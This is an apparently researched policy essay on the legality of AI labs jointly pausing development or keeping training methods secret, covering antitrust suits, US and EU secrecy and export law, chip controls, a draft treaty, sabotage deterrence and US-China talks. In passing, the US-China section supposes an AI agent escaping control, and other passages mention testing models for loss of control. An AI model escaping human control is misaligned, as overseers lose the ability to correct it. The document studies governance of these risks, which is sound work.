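An enforceable agreement might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, which means they condemn them without considering the justification.

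A joint pause in AI development is at least formally an agreement to limit output. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) examines a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which evaluators test each lab's model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and other labs stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger.

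Felstead thinks the legal risk depends on how firmly the labs commit themselves:

- If each lab decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little risk.
- If each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the scheme is easier to defend, but one lab's failed test still reduces another's output.
- If the labs sign a joint agreement, a court might find it illegal per se.

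A pause needs firm commitments, checks and penalties to work, and these are also the best evidence that competitors made an unlawful agreement.

Safety may not be an adequate defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful. Felstead sees some merit in treating AI differently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

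In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. The case explains why regulators distrust competitors who agree to innovate more slowly for the public good, but it doesn't show that the AI labs' safety concerns are false.

A case against an agreement that covered only publication would be harder to predict. The labs would still compete to sell their models, so the agreement would look less like a limit on output. But smaller companies and universities rely on published methods, and could argue that the leading labs had agreed to cut off their supply. That argument would be stronger if the labs kept exchanging the methods privately, as the physicists planned to do with fission papers in 1939. Section 1 doesn't apply to a single lab that keeps its own secrets,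 because it has made no agreement.

### Do the labs need an exemption?

Amodei wrote that the government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies unlawfully agreed to improve their products more slowly. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs present Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. They don't allege that the safety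 concerns are fake.

In November a federal judge in California refused to separate SpaceXAI from a proposed class action over the labs' collaboration (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling was procedural and doesn't settle whether the companies broke the law. The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, and several executives who publicly support the same idea may not have made one.

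Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Some senators had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

Opponents suspect the companies' motives. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that request both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes both.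 Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse.

Commentators agree more on whether labs may legally discuss safety than on whether they may agree to slow down. Lehane saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety, and several antitrust experts pointed to an earlier government statement that allows companies to share cybersecurity information. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. None of this shows that labs could lawfully agree to stop training.

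The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a group of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the authorities. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes some who suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. One expert warned that if officials could excuse a loss of competition for the sake of safety, they might later do so for other political aims. The Chamber chose the experts and published only a selection of unnamed answers, so these may not represent the views of the wider profession.

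Guidance would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but it wouldn't bind state attorneys general or prevent private lawsuits like *Buist*. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution. If Congress required every developer to stop at a defined danger threshold, obeying the law wouldn't be a conspiracy. The statute would also bind developers that had refused to join an agreement.

### Can the US government impose secrecy?

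American officials can't simply classify a private lab's method, because the executive order on classified information covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. That could include work under a government contract. To keep other research secret, the government needs a specific law.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies when someone seeks a patent. If a defence agency decides that publication would harm national security, the patent office must withhold the patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it indefinitely. Several thousand orders are in force. An applicant who disobeys can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years.

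Wartime orders held back later invention. A more basic weakness here is that the Act relies on patent applications, and a lab that wants to keep its method secret has no reason to file one. A second developer that doesn't file either, and hasn't heard of any order, can publish freely. Orders can also fail under public pressure. Davida received one in 1978 for a cipher device he designed at the University of Wisconsin, and the government withdrew it within months after the university protested.

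The Atomic Energy Act is the strongest American precedent for secrecy that binds everyone. It defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, and on the production of nuclear material or its use to generate energy, unless the government has declassified them. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the restriction applies from the moment someone has the idea, even if that person works alone and has never seen a government document. The Act doesn't cover AI methods. Congress could write a similar law for them, but the law would have to distinguish dangerous methods from the ordinary mathematics and programming that thousands of companies use.

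The US Export Administration Regulations can require a licence to send listed, unpublished technology abroad, and telling a foreign national about it inside the United States can count as an export. Listing an AI research method could therefore matter a great deal to labs with international staff, but it wouldn't stop one American citizen from explaining the method to another.

The regulations also exclude most published information and "fundamental research", meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. The rules can therefore cover a method while a company keeps it secret, then stop covering it once an independent discoverer publishes it. A January 2025 rule would have put the weights of the most powerful closed models under export control, but it exempted openly published weights and didn't cover training methods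 as such. The government announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule.

### Free speech

A broader law would have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are orders that forbid publication in advance. A lab that wants to keep its method secret has no reason to challenge such an order, so the challenge would come from a rival or an academic who finds the same method and wants to publish it.

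In 1979 the US government won a court order temporarily blocking *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had worked this out from public sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin accepted that some of the article was nevertheless restricted data, and he thought that wrongly ruling for the magazine might contribute to nuclear war. In September a newspaper printed a letter with similar information from another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine published the article.

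The injunction lasted about six months, even though the government could hardly have had a more favourable law or subject. No appeals court ruled on it, so it is weak authority for similar orders. Still, the judge's decision suggests that a court might restrain a publication if it expected immediate and catastrophic harm. Few training methods would meet that standard, because turning one into a particular attack takes several more costly steps.

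Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint on source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case with more judges, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and a judge eventually dismissed the suit. The 1999 decision in *Bernstein* is often cited, but it no longer has legal force.

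*Junger v. Daley* (2000) left a firmer precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. Another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it also recognised that the government has more room to regulate code than ordinary speech, because code makes computers do things. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were lawful.

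A paper that explains an AI method in words and equations would probably have stronger protection than the programs in these cases. Trained weights may have less, since people can't read billions of numbers as an explanation. The government would also find it easier to ban companies from using a training technique than from describing it. A ban on use could bind independent discoverers without banning publication, but inspectors would need some way to see what each company was doing.

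### The 2026 interventions in model releases

In June 2026 the US government, which had already blocked the deployment of Anthropic's Fable over cybersecurity risks, told OpenAI to delay the public release of GPT-5.6. Altman told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview period, and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim called this a de facto licensing system, though one without defined standards for what makes a model safe to release.

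The government also imposed an export ban on Fable. Legion, a legal technology company, sued over the restrictions on Fable and another Anthropic model, Mythos, saying the restrictions threatened its existence. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called for a more formal system, with mandatory tests of models for cyber and biological risks, loss of control, and the ability to automate AI research.

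All these measures concern who may use a finished model. The reported restrictions didn't require OpenAI or Anthropic to keep a training method secret, and they didn't stop a rival from finding or publishing the same method. Even a test for automated research would measure what a model can do rather than what its developers have learned.

Release controls can still slow independent discovery indirectly, because they delay the kind of public demonstration that helped o1's rivals. But two weeks is a short delay, rivals can learn from the news coverage that a powerful model exists, and the developer can use the model internally in the meantime.

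Other recent American law promotes disclosure. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, although they may leave out trade secrets.

### The European Union

EU law has similar gaps. The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model already on the market, but that doesn't make the underlying method secret. EU export rules for technology with both civilian and military uses exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain. Member states handle secrecy orders on patents.

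European competition law is also a serious obstacle to a private slowdown. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond the legal minimum, even though better technology was available. Daimler escaped a fine because it revealed the cartel. EU law allows some restrictive agreements that improve products or promote technical progress, but the companies have to show that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restriction is indispensable and that substantial competition remains. AI labs could argue that customers benefit from safer models, but they would have more trouble showing that a joint slowdown was indispensable if each could have made its own model safer alone.

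## How could restrictions reach developers in other countries?

A government has little direct power over a foreign laboratory that finds the same method as a domestic company. It can try to block the method's export, restrict the chips the laboratory needs, negotiate a treaty that limits research, or threaten to damage the laboratory's projects. Of these, only a treaty would forbid independent discovery, and no government has signed one.

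| Route | What it acts on | Whom it reaches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on technology | Transfer of information | People and companies under the exporting country's law | Foreigners can still find the method themselves |
| Controls on chips and cloud computing | Testing and use of a method | Anyone who depends on the controlled chips | Better methods need less compute |
| Research treaty | The research itself | Countries that join | Small projects are hard to detect |
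| Threatened sabotage | Large projects | Any rival whose projects a state can see and damage | It risks war and leaves the idea intact |

### Export controls on technology

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is the main international forum for export controls on conventional arms and on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Its 42 members include the United States, Russia and almost all EU countries, but not China. Members agree on common lists of items, and each government requires export licences for them under its own law.

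The lists include technology, which here means the specific information someone needs to develop, produce or use a product. Basic research and published information are exempt, as they are under the American and EU rules, so even a listed training method would become exempt once anyone published it.

Adding to the lists is hard because any member can block a decision. Russia has consistently vetoed additions since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025), an analysis by the American law firm Akin. The EU has responded by adding its own entries. The latest took effect on 20 November 2026 and cover more data-centre chips and chipmaking equipment, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). The same update removed the general control on technology for developing, producing or using quantum computers, but the computers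 remain on the list.

Even a perfect export control would delay a foreign rival only until it found the method itself. In the earlier waiting-time model, a given rival got the method after an average of 30 months if it had to find it independently, or 8.6 months if the method could also leak. Controls that halved the rate of leaks would raise the average wait to 13.3 months, and controls that stopped every leak would raise it to 30 months.

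China has its own controls. In 2020 it added the technology behind personalised recommendations to its list of restricted exports, while the United States was pressing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app. In 2026 it began to require AI founders, researchers and executives at private companies to get approval before travelling abroad if officials consider them strategically important, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. They include some at Alibaba and DeepSeek. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reports that by September the requirement also covered the spouses and children of some of them. Both articles carry Bloomberg reporting based on unnamed sources, so the number of people affected is unclear.

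Formal rules followed on 15 September, with exit bans for people whom officials consider a danger to industrial or technological security. China also ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, and reportedly barred two Manus co-founders from leaving China.

Travel curbs make it harder for a researcher to join a foreign competitor or talk too freely at a conference. They don't stop an American laboratory from finding the same method, or Chinese companies from publishing their work. DeepSeek published R1's training method in 2025, and Chinese developers still release the weights of capable models such as GLM 5.2. The curbs could also send some knowledge abroad sooner. Bloomberg's report suggests that ambitious engineers may leave early in their careers, presumably before they become important enough to need permission to travel.

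### Chips and rented computing power

A rival that knows a method still has to test it, train a model with it and run that model for customers. All of this takes compute, so a government that controls the supply of chips can slow the use of even a widely known method.

The United States has this power because so few companies make AI chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out that Nvidia designs most of these chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine needed to make them.

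Scarce compute can also slow independent discovery. Suppose a developer has to try 200 variations on average before one works, and each trial occupies 100 chips for a month. A developer with 10,000 chips can run 100 trials a month, so it needs about two months. A developer with 1,000 chips needs about 20 months. But this delay applies only to ideas that need large experiments, and many of the techniques in Barnett's catalogue didn't need them.

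The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese companies have responded by renting chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 (cited in Singh, 2026, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts these rentals. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", wherever the data centre is. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s. The rule also covers customers who train models on a Chinese company's behalf, according to Katten's *Commerce Department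 Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

A company could do a lot of research below that threshold. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10^24 arithmetic operations, so 750 would take about 16 days. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, which 750 chips could perform in about two months. A company could test many methods, or train another R1, without reaching the threshold. It might also be able to rent more chips from several unconnected data centres, because the rule only counts capacity together when data centres are linked. Experiments are easier to split up this way than a single large training run. The rule is a much bigger obstacle to training a frontier model.

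Enforcement is another problem. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, alleged in a social media post in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from export to China. The allegation remains unproven.

Shortages also give developers a reason to look for methods that save compute. Epoch AI suggests that developers with little compute are more willing to take risks on such ideas, and cites DeepSeek's GRPO as an example of their inventiveness. Epoch still doubts that they will innovate faster overall, because richer laboratories can test more ideas. Some advances, including the transformer, save more compute in larger training runs, so a known method can be less useful to a developer with few chips.

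### A fixed limit and a falling requirement

Export rules leave some countries with less compute than others. A treaty could instead set one limit for everyone, as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed. But the compute needed for a given result keeps falling.

Suppose that reaching some dangerous capability takes C₀ operations today, and better methods divide the requirement by *g* each year. After *t* years it is C₀/g^t. If the limit is *k* times below today's requirement, developers can reach the capability within the limit after

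t = ln(k)/ln(g) years.

If the requirement falls threefold a year, it reaches a limit set ten times below today's level in ln(10)/ln(3), or about 2.1 years. It reaches a limit set 100 times below today's level in 4.2 years, so making the limit ten times stricter adds only about two years.

Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. If an advance of that size came just after the tenfold limit took effect, ordinary progress would use up the remaining margin in less than four months.

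These figures may understate how long the limit would remain effective. The threefold yearly gain comes from a period when researchers published openly and had more compute every year, and a limit might slow the search for better methods. If the yearly gain fell to 1.5-fold, the tenfold margin would last 5.7 years.

Regulators could also lower the limit each year, but then they would have to find and monitor ever smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues would ban more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. If methods kept improving threefold a year, the same protection would require a limit of about five chips after one year and one chip after two and a half. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues think may be impossible and would certainly be undesirable. They conclude that a compute limit can't last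 unless governments also restrict research.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at every intellectual task, until it is safe to do so, which they think could take decades.

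They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The draft therefore has the United States and China lead a coalition that recruits as many other countries as possible and puts pressure on those that refuse.

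The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Its eighth article restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to develop
- ways to spread training across many sites, or otherwise avoid the limits
- advances in the manufacture of AI chips
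- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A division of the treaty's technical body would decide which restricted research to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Every member country would have a representative in the division, which could also change the definitions as the field developed. Members couldn't fund, teach, publish or otherwise assist prohibited work, and each would need a national agency to enforce the ban with penalties.

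Unlike trade-secret law or export controls, this ban would apply to independent discoverers. National agencies would set up secure channels for reporting and containing accidental discoveries of prohibited ideas, then pass the reports to the international division. Because that division would have staff from rival governments, a system meant to contain dangerous methods could also spread them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information.

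Deciding what to ban would be difficult. The draft permits research on specific applications, such as medicine or robotics, if it doesn't advance general abilities. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in work on a small mathematics model, and the method later became central to R1. To restrict GRPO in February 2024, a regulator would have had to recognise a general training method in what looked like a specialised project. Flow matching began as a way to generate images and later spread to speech, proteins and robotics. A ban broad enough to cover most such methods would also stop much useful work.

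Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that governments currently lack the political will for the treaty they propose. They suggest starting with small steps, such as sharing information. Any obligations on research would come later, so the early stages wouldn't limit independent discovery.

### Can inspectors verify an idea?

A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs a lot of electricity, cooling and equipment. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. By contrast, a new training method may need only a few people and a small computer, and its owners can keep it in their heads.

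The draft would therefore have inspectors watch people as well. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted subjects or now worked on related ones, and track where they were employed. Auditors would work inside organisations whose projects were easy to confuse with banned research. Whistleblowers could receive money and asylum.

The leading AI companies may employ few enough technical staff to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate the number at about 5,000, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to frontier development. Watching these staff would make it hard for a government to revive a frontier laboratory in secret, but it wouldn't reveal a talented newcomer from outside the group. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge.

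Whistleblowers are also more likely to expose large projects. If each member of a secret project has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, a 100-person project has an 87% chance of being exposed that year, and a five-person project has a 10% chance. A government can lower both figures by choosing loyal staff. Asylum would do little for a Chinese researcher who couldn't get permission to travel. The draft also lets a researcher's own government oversee the interviews, which would discourage frank answers.

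Monitoring large experiments could catch methods developed in secret. Inspectors would check that training runs between the two thresholds used only approved techniques. An unfamiliar technique would be evidence that somebody had done restricted research, much as Flerov inferred from the disappearance of fission papers that secret work was under way. However, inspectors would have to see enough of the code to recognise the technique, so companies would be exposing their methods to foreign governments.

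This check would not cover smaller experiments. The draft requires no approval below 10^22 operations, which sixteen H100s can perform in about a week. Many techniques in Barnett's catalogue would have fitted within these limits, so researchers could develop similar ones unnoticed, though they couldn't use them openly in a large model.

AI systems that can do research make verification even harder. The treaty would let companies keep running existing models, and Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that those models were not obviously capable of advancing AI research much. In 2026 a public model supplied most of the ideas for two papers on quantum cryptography. If models can do the same for training methods, a few people could conduct banned research through an ordinary chatbot, and inspectors would have to monitor what people ask the models as well as how companies train them.

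### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments that can't agree on a treaty might try to restrain one another by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a situation called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction. If one country seemed close to building an AI system that would let it dominate the others, its rivals could disable the project. Each government would expect this and hold back from building such a system.

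A rival could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing a dynamic that may soon exist and explaining how to keep it stable, not advocating attacks.

Countries have sabotaged each other's nuclear programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mentions American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's programme and Allied sabotage of Germany's in the Second World War, when commandos and bombers attacked the Norwegian plant that made heavy water. These operations targeted equipment and materials that were hard to replace. An attack on a data centre would likewise destroy chips, which could delay the use of a method, but the developer's staff would still know the method and could use it again elsewhere.

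*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and could damage it. Satellites can detect a large construction project but not a better algorithm. If an advance cut the compute needed for a dangerous system tenfold, a rival might not know which buildings to watch. Spies inside the laboratory could tell the rival, but they would probably also learn the method, so the spying that supports deterrence would help the idea spread.

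Better defences could make mutual deterrence more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone. A government would then have to choose between accepting its rival's project and risking a war. The paper also argues that mutual deterrence has an advantage over an open race, because it would slow both sides down.

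Deterrence would also do little to prevent ordinary independent discoveries. No government is likely to attack another over a cheaper training method, and its rivals would probably not believe a threat to do so. Sabotage is a credible threat only against a few very large projects, and by the time those projects exist, several countries may already have the ideas behind them.

### The US–China dialogue

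The United States and China are far from agreeing on a research treaty or a system of deterrence, but in September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular discussions on AI and to set up a channel for urgent warnings about incidents. The first talks were due in November.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China expected to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). He had earlier suggested that they might discuss uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports.

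Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). At the summit, Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI, while Xi called for closer coordination on safety. The details of the warning channel were still unsettled that day, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* ("Xi Jinping's request to the US").

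None of the announced topics concerns limits on AI research or on publishing methods. Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected neither technological cooperation nor comprehensive governance to be on the agenda. VOA also reported on a panel discussion where Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said that September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He added that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. The new restrictions on rented chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

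Even the warning channel raises the problem of secrecy, on a smaller scale. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and that whether the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A government explaining why an AI agent escaped control might have to reveal something about how the developer trained it. Trump and Xi are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

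## What do international law and norms allow?

A government that restricts AI research has to follow the treaties it has joined and customary international law, the unwritten rules that states observe because they regard them as binding. Nearly all of these rules predate modern AI, so lawyers have to apply them by analogy. They give governments much more freedom to control chips than to stop people from publishing ideas, and very little freedom to attack another country's laboratories.

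### Freedom of research

Article 15 of the 1966 International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights requires governments to respect the freedom that scientific research needs, to help spread science, and to recognise everyone's right to enjoy its benefits. Article 4 allows limits on these rights only if the limits are set by law, are compatible with the nature of the rights, and serve solely to promote the general welfare in a democratic society. More than 170 countries are parties, including China, which ratified the covenant in 2001. The United States has signed but not ratified it, so it doesn't have to comply.

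*General comment No. 25 on science and economic, social and cultural rights* (Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, 2020) sets out how the experts who monitor the covenant interpret Article 15. They say scientists have, in principle, a right to publish their results. A government that limits the content of research bears a "strict burden of justification" and must choose the least restrictive measure that would work.

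The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights binds governments, not companies, so a lab that keeps its own method secret doesn't breach it. However, the committee that monitors the covenant wants governments to ensure that any contract that stops a researcher from publishing is reasonable, proportionate and consistent with the public interest. Confidentiality agreements at AI labs are such contracts. The committee also objects to unjustified restrictions on the movement of people and knowledge between countries. China's travel restrictions on AI researchers would be hard to defend by that standard, especially where they extend to spouses and children.

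The committee accepts limits on research freedom. It considers global regulation necessary for technologies such as AI and urges governments to make agreements against the most dangerous ones. But it also wants the public to learn about the risks of controversial research and decide whether to accept them. The public can't easily judge a method that nobody is allowed to describe, though a government could disclose the danger without revealing the method.

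General comments carry weight with courts and governments but are not law. *Innovating in uncharted terrain* (Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann) describes this one as a non-binding pronouncement.

The Recommendation on Open Science from UNESCO (2021), the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, is also non-binding. According to UNESCO, 193 countries adopted it, though the United States was not a member at the time. The recommendation calls for scientific knowledge to be as open as possible but accepts proportionate restrictions for reasons including national security, confidentiality and intellectual property. It also allows holders of restricted data or code to share it with selected users, and recognises that the need for a restriction may change. A lab that gave a method to trusted defenders first and published it later could therefore claim to follow the recommendation.

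### Freedom of expression

Article 19 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) protects the freedom to seek, receive and share "information and ideas of all kinds, regardless of frontiers". This covers scientific papers. Governments may restrict the freedom by law where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals.

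The United States ratified this covenant in 1992 but declared that people can't rely on it directly in American courts. China signed it in 1998 but hasn't ratified it. Each of the two leading AI countries is therefore a party to only one of the two covenants. Most European countries are parties to both.

A government can also suspend Article 19 during an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. It has to tell the other parties to the treaty what it has suspended and why. The discovery of one AI method would rarely be an emergency on that scale.

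### A ban on publishing one method

Suppose a government bans anyone on its territory from publishing a training method that makes AI systems much better at attacking computer networks. General comment No. 34 of the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors compliance with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, sets out how to judge such a ban.

The ban needs a public law that is precise enough for people to know what they may not do and that limits officials' discretion. But a law that described a secret method precisely would reveal it. The law could instead define a class of dangerous methods and let an agency send orders to individual researchers. However, the agency couldn't send an order to an independent discoverer until it knew about the discovery. For the agency to learn of it in time, the law would have to make many researchers submit harmless papers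 for review.

The ban must also serve a permitted purpose, such as national security. Keeping a national lead in the AI market doesn't qualify. The committee also says that secrecy laws generally should not cover scientific progress.

Necessity is the hardest test. The government has to identify the precise threat and show a direct and immediate connection between the publication and it. That is difficult for a training method, which is several steps away from any particular attack. The ban must also be able to protect against the threat and be the least intrusive measure that would. If limiting access to the finished model would give the same protection, the ban would fail this test.

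The claim that a ban can protect anyone is weaker when other groups are likely to rediscover the method. Suppose network operators need nine months to strengthen their defences. Five groups abroad are looking for the method, each would take 30 months on average to find it, and any of them would publish it at once. The chance that none of them publishes within nine months is e^(−9/6), or 22%. With only one foreign group looking, the chance is e^(−9/30), or 74%, so the government has a much better case.

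Rediscovery also affects how long a ban can remain proportionate, meaning its benefit justifies its burden. With five foreign groups, a ban of *T* months keeps the method secret for an average of 6 × (1 − e^(−T/6)) months. That is 4.7 months for a nine-month ban and six months for a five-year ban. The longer ban would add about 1.3 months of secrecy and require researchers to stay silent for 51 more months.

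A ban can be lawful even if the idea is likely to be rediscovered. The government has a reasonable case for a short ban if defenders are using the time to make a specific repair, but its case is weak if it can't name anyone doing so.

The European Court of Human Rights dealt with a similar problem in *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991). British courts had banned newspapers from printing material from *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a former intelligence officer. The European court accepted the ban for the period before July 1987, when the book came out in the United States. After that the information was no longer confidential, and the court found that continuing the ban violated the newspapers' rights. The judgment applied the European Convention on Human Rights, which doesn't bind the United States or China, but its reasoning fits AI research well, where a ban on publishing a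 method should end when somebody publishes the same method elsewhere.

Before that happens, judges would have to rely on forecasts. The government has the burden of proof, and the United Nations committee does not defer to governments on whether a restriction was necessary. Yet most of the evidence about how close foreign laboratories are to finding the idea would come from intelligence agencies, which would be reluctant to disclose it. The committee also cannot enforce its conclusions.

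### Trade secrets and chips

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has 166 members, including the United States, China and the European Union. Its treaty on trade-related intellectual property, known as TRIPS, sets minimum standards for protecting ideas. The WTO's least-developed members don't have to apply most of these standards until July 2034.

Article 39 of TRIPS requires WTO members to protect valuable secrets that their holders have taken reasonable steps to guard. The holder must be able to stop others from acquiring, using or disclosing the information "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices", such as through breach of contract or breach of confidence. A rival that does its own research and finds a method that another lab has kept secret has done nothing dishonest, so Article 39 gives that lab no claim against the rival.

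The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods such as chips. It prohibits most bans on exports, and it generally requires members to treat one another's trade equally. A government that refuses to sell AI chips to one country therefore needs an exception. Article XXI lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in any of three situations:

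- The action relates to nuclear materials.
- It relates to trade in arms, or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment.
- The member takes it in time of war or another emergency in international relations.

Members may also withhold information if disclosure would harm their essential security, and may carry out their obligations under the UN Charter to maintain peace. Article 73 of TRIPS contains the same exceptions, so it could protect a government that refused to publish a patent application on a sensitive method.

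For decades governments disagreed about whether anyone could review a member's use of Article XXI. A WTO panel first ruled on the question in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019). Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia replied that Article XXI applied and that the panel had no power to examine the matter. The United States also argued that such claims were beyond review.

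The panel rejected both arguments and decided that it could judge objectively whether one of the listed situations existed. An emergency in international relations could be armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state, but ordinary political or economic disputes were not enough. It found that relations between Russia and Ukraine since 2014 qualified, partly because the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict and several countries had imposed sanctions.

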